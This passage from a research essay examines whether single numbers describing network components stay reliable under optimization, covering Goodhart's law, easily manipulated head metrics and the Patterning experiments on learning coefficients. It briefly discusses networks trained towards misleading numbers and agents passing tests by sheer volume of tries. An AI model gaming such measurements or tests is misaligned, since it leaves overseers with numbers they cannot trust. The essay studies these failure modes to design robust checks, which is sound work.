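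Models are also weaker at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A good idea that nobody published in 2026 would score badly on this test, but the result is still relevant here because a proposal for a component's number would have to be concrete.

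These limits may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will soon understand itself, making human theorising pointless. They expect that, for some time, breakthroughs will come from people working with AI, and argue that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can understand.

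An agent could also make up for weak judgment by trying far more candidates than a person could, but more of them would then pass by luck. If an agent tries 10,000 worthless numbers and each has a 1% chance of passing the tests, about 100 will pass. Researchers would have to hide a final set of contexts from the agent and use it only once.

### Training a network to change the number

So far, nothing in training has rewarded the network for producing a misleading number. That changes if developers train it to reach a target for that number. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people use it as a target. This worry was behind David Manheim's objection in the comments on *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*. Wentworth replied that people have to discover which quantities are natural to measure. Manheim thought that metrics for anything else need especially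 careful design.

A natural quantity such as pressure might remain a better predictor than an exam grade when people try to raise it. A student can raise a grade by understanding the subject, memorising answers or cheating, but an employer who hires on grades wants only understanding. We can raise the pressure in a box by adding gas, heating the gas or shrinking the box, and all three increase the force on the walls. Raising the reading without increasing the force would require tampering with the gauge.

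An inexact number can still be useful under optimization if its error is always small. Suppose a score is always within 1 point of the value we care about. If we pick the option with the highest score, we lose at most 2 points compared with the best option, because our pick's true value may be 1 point below its score and the best option's may be 1 point above its own. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is about measures that fail completely in some situations. In the standard story, Soviet planners judged a factory by how many nails it made, and it switched to making huge numbers of useless tacks. Training may likewise push a network towards the cases where a number fails, which is a reason to require a number that works almost without exception.

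Several of the numbers in earlier sections would be easy to manipulate. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halving its output weights leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same, so any number based only on the size of the input weights can change while the neuron's effect on the network doesn't. Training a network to lower one head's ablation score could cause a second head to learn the same function. Removing either head alone would then do little harm, even though the first still does as much as before.

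Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, have come closest to testing what happens when such a number is deliberately changed. They start from susceptibilities, which measure how each head's learning coefficient would change if there were slightly more of some kind of text, and work backwards to find the text that would produce a desired change. Suppose 1% more code raised head A's coefficient by 2 and head B's by 1, while 1% more dialogue raised both by 1. To raise A's by 1 without changing B's, we would add 1% more code and remove 1% of the dialogue.

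This works only because the two kinds of text affect the heads in different proportions. If one number per head were enough to describe the responses, every kind of text would change A and B in the same ratio, and no mixture could change one without changing the other.

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit in the small sixteen-head model from the earlier susceptibility research. They found the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, which mostly belonged to repeated phrases. They then trained four models at each of four settings, in which these tokens counted for nothing, the usual amount, twice as much or four times as much. Induction heads almost never formed when the tokens counted for nothing. Making the tokens count for more than usual caused the heads to form earlier and become stronger, and models at the highest setting often had three induction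 heads where ordinary ones had one or two.

We would expect a network to stop learning to copy repeated phrases if training ignored them, so the result mainly shows that the tokens identified using susceptibilities were the right ones. As a side effect, the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets shifted somewhat.

The second experiment is a better test of the learning coefficient itself. Small transformers learned to tell whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are badly nested, so a network could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting. The omitted strings showed which rule a network had learned, because only a network that checked nesting rejected them.

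In theory, when two solutions fit the data equally well, learning favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. Both solutions gave the same answer on these strings, so adding them to the data didn't directly teach a network which solution to prefer. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

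| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| Added strings meant to make nesting harder | 0.4% |
| Added strings meant to make counting harder | 49.7% |

With the first kind of added string, the coefficient for nesting rose, the coefficient for counting hardly changed, and all 100 networks learned to count. With the second kind, more networks learned to check nesting, as intended. These strings should have raised the coefficient for counting, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the one for nesting more. The difference between the coefficients still predicted which way the networks would shift, even though the susceptibilities had wrongly predicted how each coefficient would change. Wang and Murfet suggest that those predictions failed because the method assumes tiny changes to the data, and theirs were too large.

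The number therefore remained predictive after Wang and Murfet deliberately changed it. But they made only two interventions, and random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. Each coefficient described a whole network rather than a single head. They also changed only the data, so training did not reward the networks for producing a misleading coefficient.

As a harder test, researchers in the illustrative study could take a head with a large number and continue training the model with a penalty on that number until it halved, while keeping performance on ordinary text the same. They would give a second copy the same amount of extra training without the penalty, to show what training alone does. If the one-number law holds, the head's effect should now be half as large in every context, including kinds of text not used to calculate the number or train the model. The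 researchers would also remove the head together with others, in case a backup had taken over its work. If the number had halved but removing the head still hurt performance on legal documents as much as before, the training would have lowered the number without changing what the head does.
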